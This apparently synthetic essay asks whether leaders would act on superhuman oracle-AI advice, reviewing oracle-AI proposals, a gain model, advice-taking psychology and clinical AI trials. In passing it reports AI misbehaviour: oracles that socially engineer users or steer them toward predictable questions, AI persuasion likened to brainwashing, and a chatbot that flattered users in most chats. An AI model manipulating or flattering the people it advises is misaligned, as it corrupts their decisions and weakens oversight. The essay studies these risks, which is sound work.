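# Whether Leaders Would Act on Superhuman AI Advice They Cannot Understand or Check

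## Why good advice is worth only what people do with it

An adviser-only AI, or oracle, answers questions and recommends actions but takes none itself. People who work on AI safety have mostly discussed such systems as a way to benefit from a very capable AI at less risk than one that acts on its own would pose. It is hard to know whether presidents, commanders and chief executives would follow an oracle's advice. Their decisions carry high stakes and nobody can rehearse them, and a system better at strategy than any human would sometimes recommend something that the best human strategists believe is wrong.

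### The oracle idea and its critics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and examines ways of controlling one. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of AI, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15*: an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of goals that may lie far in the future. Bostrom reasons that an owner who would have to shut a genie away from the physical world to feel safe might do better to withhold that access from the start and ask for blueprints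 instead of actions.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a similar system, the "tool AI", in an essay. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes that essay at length before arguing against it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by using the available data to calculate which action would do best on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool only shows a person the action, its likely intermediate results and the best alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route that the driver is free to ignore.

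*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), makes the fullest recent case for this approach. They trace the worst risks to systems that pursue goals, because almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gather power. They propose instead a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities attached. They also note that an answer can change the world by itself, as when an election forecast shifts the election, so they would have the system predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no influence.

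Critics made a broader version of that point early on. *Re: Passive AI*, a message on the SL4 mailing list about Bostrom's proposal, objects that anyone who asks such a system for a plan lets it reshape the world as far as a human intermediary allows. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the oracle strategy, arguing that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, since it has to decide what to think about. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, warns of traps, social engineering and dependence, though he still rates oracles strictly safer than general AIs. Bostrom notes that even an oracle that works perfectly can serve someone with bad aims.

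Most of these dangers arise only if somebody follows the AI's advice. So the more readily leaders follow it, the greater both the danger and the benefit.

### Advice as a route to power

According to one argument, advice alone could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. A state already has ministries, laboratories, an army and a diplomatic service, the argument goes, so it needs good moves for them to make more than it needs a machine that can act. If a system kept supplying better moves than any rival's staff could find, in every field, the state's lead would grow until nobody could close it. Bostrom's scheme lends the argument some support. In his view, oracles, genies and sovereigns can more or less emulate one another, so they could ultimately achieve the same things. For instance, an oracle could supply the design for a sovereign.

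In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a country, a group or an individual on geopolitical strategy, with large gains in diplomacy, military planning, research and economic policy. If one country's military controlled a great many such AIs and other countries had nothing equivalent, he expects those others to lose at every turn, as mice would in a war with humans. But the AI in his scenario can also steer armed drones, read the world's communications and run propaganda, so his conclusion does not fully apply to a system that can only give advice.

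In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the argument's basic assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. An adviser-only system could become much more intelligent without becoming correspondingly more powerful, because a person must choose to act on its recommendations. If that person declines, even an excellent recommendation changes nothing.

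### Three kinds of recommendation

How likely the person is to act depends a good deal on the advice, especially on whether anyone can confirm it and whether it looks right.

*Checkable advice* is hard to find, but people can confirm that it is good once they hear it. Suppose the system tells a trade minister that a forgotten clause in a treaty permits a tariff that her lawyers had thought illegal. The lawyers can check this by reading the clause that afternoon. Gwern, citing Bostrom, gives the mathematical version, which is that for some classes of problem an answer takes little work to verify even when finding it takes a great deal.

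*Plausible advice* is advice that a leader cannot check but finds reasonable. For example, a president might be advised to consult his allies before imposing sanctions. He cannot test whether this will work better than acting quickly, because he will see the outcome of only one choice. But he takes the advice because it fits what he and his staff already believe.

*Counterintuitive advice* here means advice that cannot be checked and that strikes competent people as wrong when they first hear it. Suppose a commander is told to give up a city that her troops are about to secure, because if she holds it she will lose the war eighteen months later. Her staff think this absurd, and no experiment will settle the matter before she has to decide. An explanation may not help her. *Superintelligence 15* notes that a system describing a plan before carrying it out has to leave out almost everything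 about the future, because a conversation is too short to cover it. The listener therefore depends on the system to point to the details that would change her mind.

Whether a claim is checkable depends on who has to check it and how much time they have. A claim that a ministry could confirm in a month is uncheckable for an officer who has an hour. A surprising claim still counts as checkable if people can verify it, because the surprise lasts only until someone does.

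Plausible advice adds the least, because competent people who accept a recommendation on sight would often have reached it, or something close to it, by themselves. Some ideas seem obvious only once somebody has had them, and these are still worth having. Checkable advice adds much more, because the machine can search a vast number of possibilities for solutions that people are good enough at confirming. Counterintuitive advice could also add a great deal, since it consists of good options that people would have rejected on their own. The more the adviser's judgement exceeds human judgement, the more of its best advice one would expect to be counterintuitive.

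### A simple account of the gain

The gain that a leader realises from an adviser is a sum over its recommendations, leaving out whatever the leader would have done anyway:

G = Σ vᵢ × pᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of recommendation i if the leader follows it, and pᵢ is the probability that the leader does. If the leader followed every recommendation, the gain would be Σ vᵢ.

Suppose an adviser makes ten recommendations, each worth one unit if followed. The leader would have done two of them anyway. Four others can be checked, and the leader follows such advice 90% of the time. The remaining four are counterintuitive, and the leader follows those 10% of the time.

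| Kind of advice | Number | Chance that the leader follows | Units gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible, and planned anyway | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Checkable | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Counterintuitive | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| All | 10 | | 4.0 of a possible 8 |

The leader gets half of the available gain. Of the four units lost, 3.6 come from the counterintuitive recommendations, so better ways of confirming checkable advice would recover very little.

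The fraction also depends on how much each recommendation is worth, which the example assumes is the same for all. If each counterintuitive step were worth five units instead of one, the possible gain would rise to 24 units and the realised gain only to 5.6, which is less than a quarter. If every recommendation were worth one unit, but seven of the eight useful ones were checkable and only one counterintuitive, the leader would collect 6.4 units of 8, or 80%. An oracle's value to a government therefore depends on what share of good strategy people can confirm on hearing it. That share is probably high in weapons design or code-breaking, where a test shows whether something works, and low in diplomacy.

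The sum holds only if the recommendations are independent, meaning that the value of each does not depend on whether the leader follows the others. The steps of a single plan are seldom independent. The sum also assumes that the advice is good. A mistaken recommendation has negative value, so a leader is better off ignoring it.

### Three expectations about distrust

The 90% and 10% figures are made up, and nobody can measure the real values directly because no adviser yet beats every human strategist. AI already outdoes people at some well-defined tasks. According to Gwern, human partners were making their chess programs lose games from about 2007, and route planners find routes better than any person could. Nobody has shown the same for advice to a state or a large company, where results take years. On his website as of June 2026, Amodei still placed generally superhuman AI in the future,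 as the likely result if existing scaling trends held for another year or two.

Opinion about the 10% divides three ways. One expectation is that distrust will persist and reduce the advantage. Among writers on superintelligence, Davis comes closest to this view with his general doubt that intelligence converts readily into power, though he does not discuss advisers. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that all governments will come to consult trustworthy AI advisers that reason from shared foundations, and that this will help them avoid a dangerous race for ever more capable AI. But he also gives reasons for distrust. People may be unable to validate that the advice is wise, and it may flatter each user's existing beliefs or carry the commercial bias of the company that built the system. Many groups will have a motive to advertise their AI as truthful, and outsiders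 may struggle to tell which claims to believe. These problems would give a cautious leader fair grounds for not acting on counterintuitive advice.

Gwern holds the second view, that success and rivalry will gradually reduce distrust. He argues that if a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, no improvement in the algorithm can make the whole process more than twice as fast, and a competitor who removes the overseer escapes that limit. He also argues that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. He cites "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly selected among the program's suggestions, and eventually their own mistakes were losing games. He also reads press reports on American drone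 crews as signs that operational pressure is slowly turning human control into a formality.

The June 2026 paper *From AGI to ASI* similarly forecasts that economic and practical pressure to cut back human oversight will push developers towards autonomy, even though superhuman performance may not strictly require an agent. Gwern goes further and thinks an adviser would also be less intelligent than an agent. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so it should at least match an adviser, and it can learn faster because it chooses what to try and what to study. If he is right, a leader who insists on an adviser-only system may face a rival whose AI is better and needs no permission to act.

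The accounting above shows how rivalry could push leaders to follow counterintuitive advice even when their advisers are identical. A leader who follows such advice 10% of the time gains 4 units, while one who follows it half the time gains 5.6. If the advice is good, the bolder leader pulls ahead, and the cautious one will notice. But Gwern's examples support his thesis better than high strategy would. Seconds matter in trading and drone warfare, and a chess game is decided within hours. A head of state usually has days to decide, may wait years for the result, and even then cannot tell what the rejected course would have brought. Rivals would have trouble seeing who had gained by following the advice, so the pressure to imitate them ought to be weaker and slower to build.

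The third expectation is that the adviser will overcome leaders' distrust by persuasion. Armstrong's warning about social engineering applies here, and *From AGI to ASI* describes how an AI could come to influence its users without malice. An oracle whose only aim is to minimise its future prediction errors still has an incentive to steer its users towards questions with more predictable answers. Amodei thinks that much more powerful models, given months or years of contact with a person, could be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people". He is writing about propaganda aimed at whole populations. A head of government might be harder to persuade because of a suspicious staff, or easier because of the time spent with the adviser. Such persuasion could raise the 10% considerably, but it would also make leaders more likely to follow the adviser's bad recommendations.

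## How people weigh advice from humans and from machines

Psychologists have spent about thirty years measuring how far people change their opinions when an adviser disagrees with them, which is close to what the 90% and 10% represent in the example above. Most participants are students or volunteers paid small sums to answer questions. Their behaviour is very different from a president's, but it is the best-measured evidence available.

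### The standard experiment

Most of these studies use a design known as the judge-advisor system. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version with 30 undergraduates and fifteen questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. Participants first typed their best estimate for each question, say 1905. After all fifteen questions, the computer showed them each one again with their own first estimate and another student's, say 1830, and they gave a final estimate. They earned one Israeli shekel, then worth about 30 US cents, for each final estimate with a smaller error than average.

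The experimenter then works out the weight on advice:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A participant who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and one who adopts it outright has a weight of 1. Someone who moves from 1905 to 1885 has moved 20 of the 75 years between the two estimates, a weight of 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of about a half would have been most accurate.

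The weight a person gives to advice, w, shows how much of the benefit of good advice they lose. Suppose the true value is 100 and the adviser gives exactly 100. Someone who first estimated 60 and gives the advice a weight of 0.35 revises the estimate to 60 + 0.35 × 40 = 74. The error falls from 40 to 26, so 65% of it remains. In general, when the advice is exactly right, the share of the error that remains is 1 − w.

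*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 separate samples, with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. The average was 32% when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice.

These averages are probably too high. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the figure for well-regarded advisers from 48% to 41%. Researchers also usually give a weight of zero to participants who move away from the advice, which raises the average.

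The adviser's perceived quality was the only feature of the studies that predicted how much weight people gave the advice, once the analysts had controlled for the others. The participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. The analysts could code the real accuracy of the advice for only 35% of their results and left it out of that comparison, so accuracy may still matter. But participants in these experiments usually have little to judge the advice by except the description of the adviser.

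### Why people favour their own view

People give another person's opinion less weight than their own, even when they have no reason to think themselves better informed. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) named this habit egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. In Yaniv's experiment with the historical dates, students gave advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5, although their advisers were also students and about as accurate.

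Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's. If they weigh opinions by the evidence they can find for them, they will usually favor their own. He thinks this fits the data better than vanity does, because the students who knew less took more advice. The less accurate half of his sample gave advice a weight of 0.33, and the more accurate half gave it 0.20. Someone protecting a flattering self-image would have no reason to adjust in this way.

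These students lost little accuracy by discounting the advice. Their average error fell from 56 years before the advice to 45 after it. Yaniv calculated that raising the weight they gave the advice on every answer by 0.17, the gap between the actual average weight and the best possible one, would have shrunk their errors by only another 3 to 6%. When the adviser is about as good as the person advised, most of the benefit comes from hearing a second opinion, and the exact weight hardly matters. This would not hold for an adviser who is far better. If the advice had been perfect, the same rise in weight, from 0.27 to 0.44, would have cut the remaining error from 73% of the original to 56%.

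Yaniv's next two experiments varied how far the advice was from the participant's first estimate. In the first, the computer picked other students' real estimates that were near (24 years away on average), intermediate (50 years) or far (94 years). In the second, it made up the advice by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.

| Participants | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
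| More knowledgeable, real advice | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable, real advice | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| More knowledgeable, made-up advice | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Less knowledgeable, made-up advice | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Knowledgeable people gave the least weight to the advice that disagreed with them most. Presidents and generals are also knowledgeable in their own field, or at least believe they are, and counterintuitive advice by definition disagrees with them. The students' behaviour was partly reasonable, because the better half of them were at least as accurate as the typical adviser, and an answer a century away from a well-informed guess is often wrong. They also showed a little discernment, giving more weight to made-up advice that pointed towards the truth than to advice that pointed away from it. But if an adviser really did know better, its most distant answers would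 be the most valuable. These experiments did not test whether experts would unlearn a habit that serves them well among their peers.

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form a view of an adviser quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. This matters a great deal for machines, because people see them make mistakes.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

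The best-known evidence that people hold machines to a harsher standard is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done at the school. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. In the first stage, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw the model's forecasts and how accurate those were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

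Participants' errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in this task, and 90 to 97% larger in a second task, in which they ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across all five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts had watched the model beat the human, and they too were among the least likely to choose it.

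In the first experiment, the researchers asked people to rate their confidence in the model and in themselves on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had seen no forecasts rated the model at 3.04 and themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own rated the model at 2.63 and themselves at 2.66. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own larger mistakes barely changed their confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human.

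This result is called algorithm aversion, which means choosing a human's judgement over an algorithm's even though the algorithm is known to do better. Even excellent strategic advice would sometimes fail, because the outcome of any war or negotiation depends partly on chance, and a leader who saw it fail might react as these participants did.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They used the judge-advisor design and varied whether participants believed that advice came from an algorithm or a person. In their six experiments, lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The tasks included estimates about an image and forecasts of which songs would be popular and which people would be attracted to each other.

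The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because participants in the appreciation experiments compared an algorithm with another person, while most of Dietvorst's compared it with themselves. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Similarly, Dietvorst's participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts rather than their own. Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. So a leader might well prefer the machine's plan to the foreign minister's and still prefer her own to either.

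*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It concludes that people prefer AI to humans when they think that the AI is more capable and that the decision doesn't need attention to the particular case, which the review calls personalization. The average effect is then d = 0.27, where d measures a difference in standard deviations and 0.2 is conventionally small. Otherwise people prefer humans, with d = −0.50.

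Believing that an AI is capable does not seem to be enough to make people prefer it to a human. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the results into four groups, after the removal of eight outliers. Where people thought the AI capable but also thought the decision called for personalization, they still preferred humans (d = −0.43). That group is small, with 27 results from 14 samples, and personalization there mostly concerns decisions such as medical care or job applications. But heads of state tend to think every crisis is unique, so they too could prefer human advice, even over that of an AI everyone considers brilliant.

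The review cannot predict an individual case with any confidence. Even in the group most favourable to AI, the supplement's estimate is that four out of five new studies would find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find aversion. All the studies it lists date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. Appreciation was also stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour.

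### Whether higher stakes make people more cautious

*When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could use an algorithm that was recognisably better than a human expert. They were less willing to use it when the decision was particularly important. If this holds more widely, the average weights above overstate how much leaders would heed machine advice, because nearly every decision that reaches a president is important.

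The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who only judge its quality. Bystanders rated AI and human advice about equally. People who had to decide preferred human advice, though less strongly when the matter felt remote or had little to do with them personally. Opinion polls about AI advice, and praise for it from staff who will not make the decision, may therefore be poor predictors of what a leader will do.

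It is less clear how remote a public decision feels to the person who makes it. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a digest of research, relays a suggestion that people are more open to algorithms when choosing for others, because such choices feel more distant. A president who sends troops to war is choosing for others, but she is also risking her own career and place in history. Her personal stake probably matters more, since few decisions are as closely tied to one person's name.

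### Chatbots and overreliance

Most of the work described so far used simple statistical models or bare numbers. With chatbots, which present arguments for their answers in fluent prose, the most common worry has shifted from aversion to overreliance. Overreliance means following an adviser when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, isolated the effect of AI advice by arranging for the AI to be wrong. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, which the language model they used nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, 36% of responses from people without AI were refusals, compared with 6% from people who could consult it. In the second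 experiment, the researchers used wrong answers prepared in advance, and the rates were 44% and 3%.

The AI also made people more sure of themselves. In a later experiment, average confidence rose from 29.6 without the AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When the researchers paid ten cents for each correct answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, people with the AI asked it slightly less often and got 17% right. People without the AI got 33% right under the same payments.

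The apparent conflict with algorithm aversion may arise because these participants were in a very different position. They knew almost nothing about the answers, so they had no opinion of their own to defend, and nobody had shown them the AI's mistakes. A leader would be in much the same position on an obscure technical matter, but in the opposite one on grand strategy. The effect of money is consistent with the stakes experiment, where people also relied less on the machine when more depended on the answer. But because the AI was almost always wrong, Marcoccia and colleagues could not tell whether the payments made people more discerning or merely warier of it. Mere wariness would lead a leader to reject good advice as well as bad.

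People can also rate a chatbot's advice highly without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it. After exclusions the sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Participants rated the chatbot about 0.9 standard deviations more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after the chatbot's advice, £28.30 after a human's and £30.40 after none, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

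The chat records suggest a reason, which is that the chatbot moved towards the position of the person it was talking to. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. But in chats where the advisers named a sum, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. The chatbot affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone.

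This would be a serious fault in a strategic adviser, and the simple account of the gain leaves it out. In that account, the adviser makes its counterintuitive recommendations and the leader rejects most of them. An adviser with the chatbot's habit would soften its recommendations before the leader heard them, and the leader would be delighted with the adviser. But the experiment is a mild test. How much to give to charity has no correct answer, so people had little reason to defer to anyone, and Maier and colleagues describe their evidence for no effect as only weak to moderate.

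### What small payments can show about leaders

None of these participants led a government or commanded an army, and they had nobody to consult or answer to. They earned between a few cents and about ten dollars for good answers. In 111 of the 129 samples that Bailey's team pooled, the adviser communicated with them only through a computer.

The experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. People gave advice less weight when they knew more about the subject or when their own opinion was further from the adviser's. They also gave algorithms less weight when the stakes were high or after seeing them err. A leader who hears a counterintuitive recommendation from an oracle would usually face all of these conditions at once. No experiment has combined them, so nobody knows whether their effects add up or whether one accounts for most of the reduction. Nor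 has any of these studies tested an adviser with years of visible success. People give more weight to advisers who seem better, so a long record might raise the weight well above the 48% that a favourable description achieves.

Another difficulty is that Bailey's team studied only numerical estimates, not choices between courses of action. Someone can move partway towards an advised number, but a commander must either give up a city or keep it. The findings might still apply roughly as follows. Suppose a commander thinks it 10% likely that giving up the city is the better course, her adviser puts it at 90%, and she acts on whichever option seems more likely to be right. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.39, the overall average, her estimate rises to 10 + 0.39 × 80 = 41%. It rises to 48% with the 0.48 that people give to well-regarded advisers, and to 24% with the 0.17 that Yaniv's knowledgeable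 students gave to distant advice. She keeps the city in all three cases.

If she had started at 30%, the average weight on advice would have moved her to 53%, and she would have left. So moderate discounting may do little harm to advice that seems only doubtful, but it can almost completely block counterintuitive advice. This arithmetic assumes people treat probabilities as they treat dates, which may be wrong. It also leaves out how much people vary. In Yaniv's first experiment, the weight on advice was about 0.3 or lower in 58% of cases and about 0.7 or higher in 22%, so some commanders would leave the city at once.

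*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that participants give advice little weight in the laboratory because they bring a caution that serves them well outside it, where trusting too much can be disastrous. An experimenter has no motive to ruin the person who takes the advice, but an adviser to a government might, or might serve someone who does. Leaders who gave advice similarly little weight would therefore not necessarily be foolish.

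### What makes people take more advice

The remedy for algorithm aversion with the clearest evidence is to let people make limited changes to the algorithm's answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to forecast students' test scores and let most of them choose between their own forecasts and a model's. Everyone was told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% of those who could change ten of the twenty forecasts by any amount.

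How much control people had over the forecasts hardly affected whether they chose the model, as long as they had some. In a later experiment, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move each one by ten percentiles, 71% for five and 68% for two. People changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, and their own forecasts were more accurate because they stayed close to the model. They were also more satisfied with the process and lost less confidence in the model after it made errors. Unlimited changes worked less well. In a test with airline passengers, people who could completely overrule ten forecasts were no more accurate than people who could change nothing, although far more of them had chosen the model.

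Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on remedies for people's reluctance to use algorithms and found a modest average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The most effective remedies changed the setting in which people encounter the algorithm, for example by telling them how many others found it useful or by presenting the task as more objective. Their average effect was 0.55. Giving people information about the algorithm itself has had mixed results. *In Praise of Computation* found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm divided about equally. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their choice.

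Some of these findings could help an oracle's user. A government could show a minister that her predecessors had done well by using the system, or invite her to amend its proposals before she approved them. But letting people adjust forecasts works in the laboratory because the limits are tight and the forecasts are separate, so moving one student's predicted score by two percentiles does no harm to the next prediction. A leader who amends a war plan faces no such limit, and the step she most wants to change will often be the counterintuitive one on which the others depend.

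## Why skilled professionals override a better adviser

Doctors, judges and hiring managers resemble leaders more than students do, because they are trained to make their decisions and are accountable for them. Medicine offers the best evidence, because researchers can compare the performance of doctors alone, an AI alone, and doctors who can consult the AI. Where the AI alone does best, the gap between it and the assisted doctors shows how much of its advantage they fail to use. Part of that gap comes from overrides, which are decisions that go against the AI's recommendation. The rest comes from doctors who never consult it, or who read a good suggestion and leave it out of their answer.

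### The 2024 trial

In the best-known trial, run in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half of the doctors could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual websites and reference works, and the other half had only the usual resources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The graders did not know which group a doctor was in. The cases had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

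Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it had a median score of 74%. The estimated 2-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 alone three times, and it did much better than either group of doctors, with a median score of 92%.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the questions may explain this, because GPT-4's answers depend heavily on how people phrase a request. The researchers had refined their wording over several attempts, while the doctors wrote their own without training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists two other possible explanations: doctors may have stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. It points out that the trial tested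 none of these.

The 92% also calls for some caution, because it rests on 18 answers and because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of a doctor's work. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is mainly of historical interest. Later trials tested better models and better-prepared doctors.

### Later trials found larger gains

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a second trial by Goh's group, asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients in five cases, a question with less clear-cut answers than diagnosis. The trial split the doctors into two groups of 46, and about three-quarters of them were fully qualified. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes to each case.

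*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the cases and scoring from the first trial but changed how the doctors worked with the AI. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to make its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Some of the 70 doctors saw the AI's opinion first, and the others wrote down their own answers before seeing it. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The second group's initial answers, written with only conventional resources, averaged 75% and served as the comparison for unaided doctors.

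*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the largest gain, from a trial in Pakistan. Doctors who had taken a course on language models scored 71.4% with a model's help, while equally trained doctors working without a model scored 42.6%. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the assisted doctors.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors from 21 countries multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each doctor answered 16 questions and could change each answer after seeing the AI's answer and passages from medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The reported counts imply that the AI was right about 87.5% of the time.

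The last column of this table shows how far the doctors moved from their unaided score towards the AI's.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 47–58% |
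| Doctors in Pakistan with AI training | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 71% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

The Everett trial has ranges because its paper gives two figures for the AI's own score, 90% in the summary and 87% in the results. Neither differed significantly from the assisted doctors' score. Scores from different trials are not directly comparable, because most used different questions. But once doctors had some training or a structured way to use the AI, they closed roughly half to four-fifths of the gap, far more than in the first trial. The doctors did not outscore the AI in any row.

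These shares probably overstate how often doctors would accept counterintuitive advice. The doctors were answering exam-like questions with a model answer at hand, and much of the AI's advice probably seemed sensible to them once they read it. A wrong answer also could not harm a patient.

Doctors can lose good advice by hardly using the AI, as a trial with a much newer model shows. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, expanded 2026), 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. They did better with the AI than without it, but worse than leading models working alone. Many hardly used it, and in cases where doctors did use an AI, they sent an average of 1.8 messages. Those who sent more did no better.

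The chat records show that the AI often proposed sensible steps that the doctor left out of the plan. Wu and colleagues calculated that doctors who had added all the AI's suggestions to their own plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 as they had used it. This suggests that the doctors' plans and the AI's suggestions each included useful steps that the other lacked. But the scoring gave a lot of credit for completeness, so longer plans tended to do well, and some doctors may have left out advice on counselling and follow-up because they did not see it as part of the answer. A busy leader could easily leave out suggestions too, and this is harder to notice than rejecting them.

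It is uncertain how much of this carries over to ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot assisted real consultations with specialists. The researchers found no detectable difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment between the specialists' notes from these consultations and notes from consultations without the chatbot. They took this as reassurance that the doctors were not simply copying the AI, but it also means that, on this measure, the chatbot had no visible influence on their decisions.

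### When the AI is wrong

Professionals are sometimes right to override an adviser, so trials in which researchers planted errors matter as much as those in which they didn't. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, and for half of the doctors the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

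In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors offered sound AI recommendations scored 84.9%, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. The study had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

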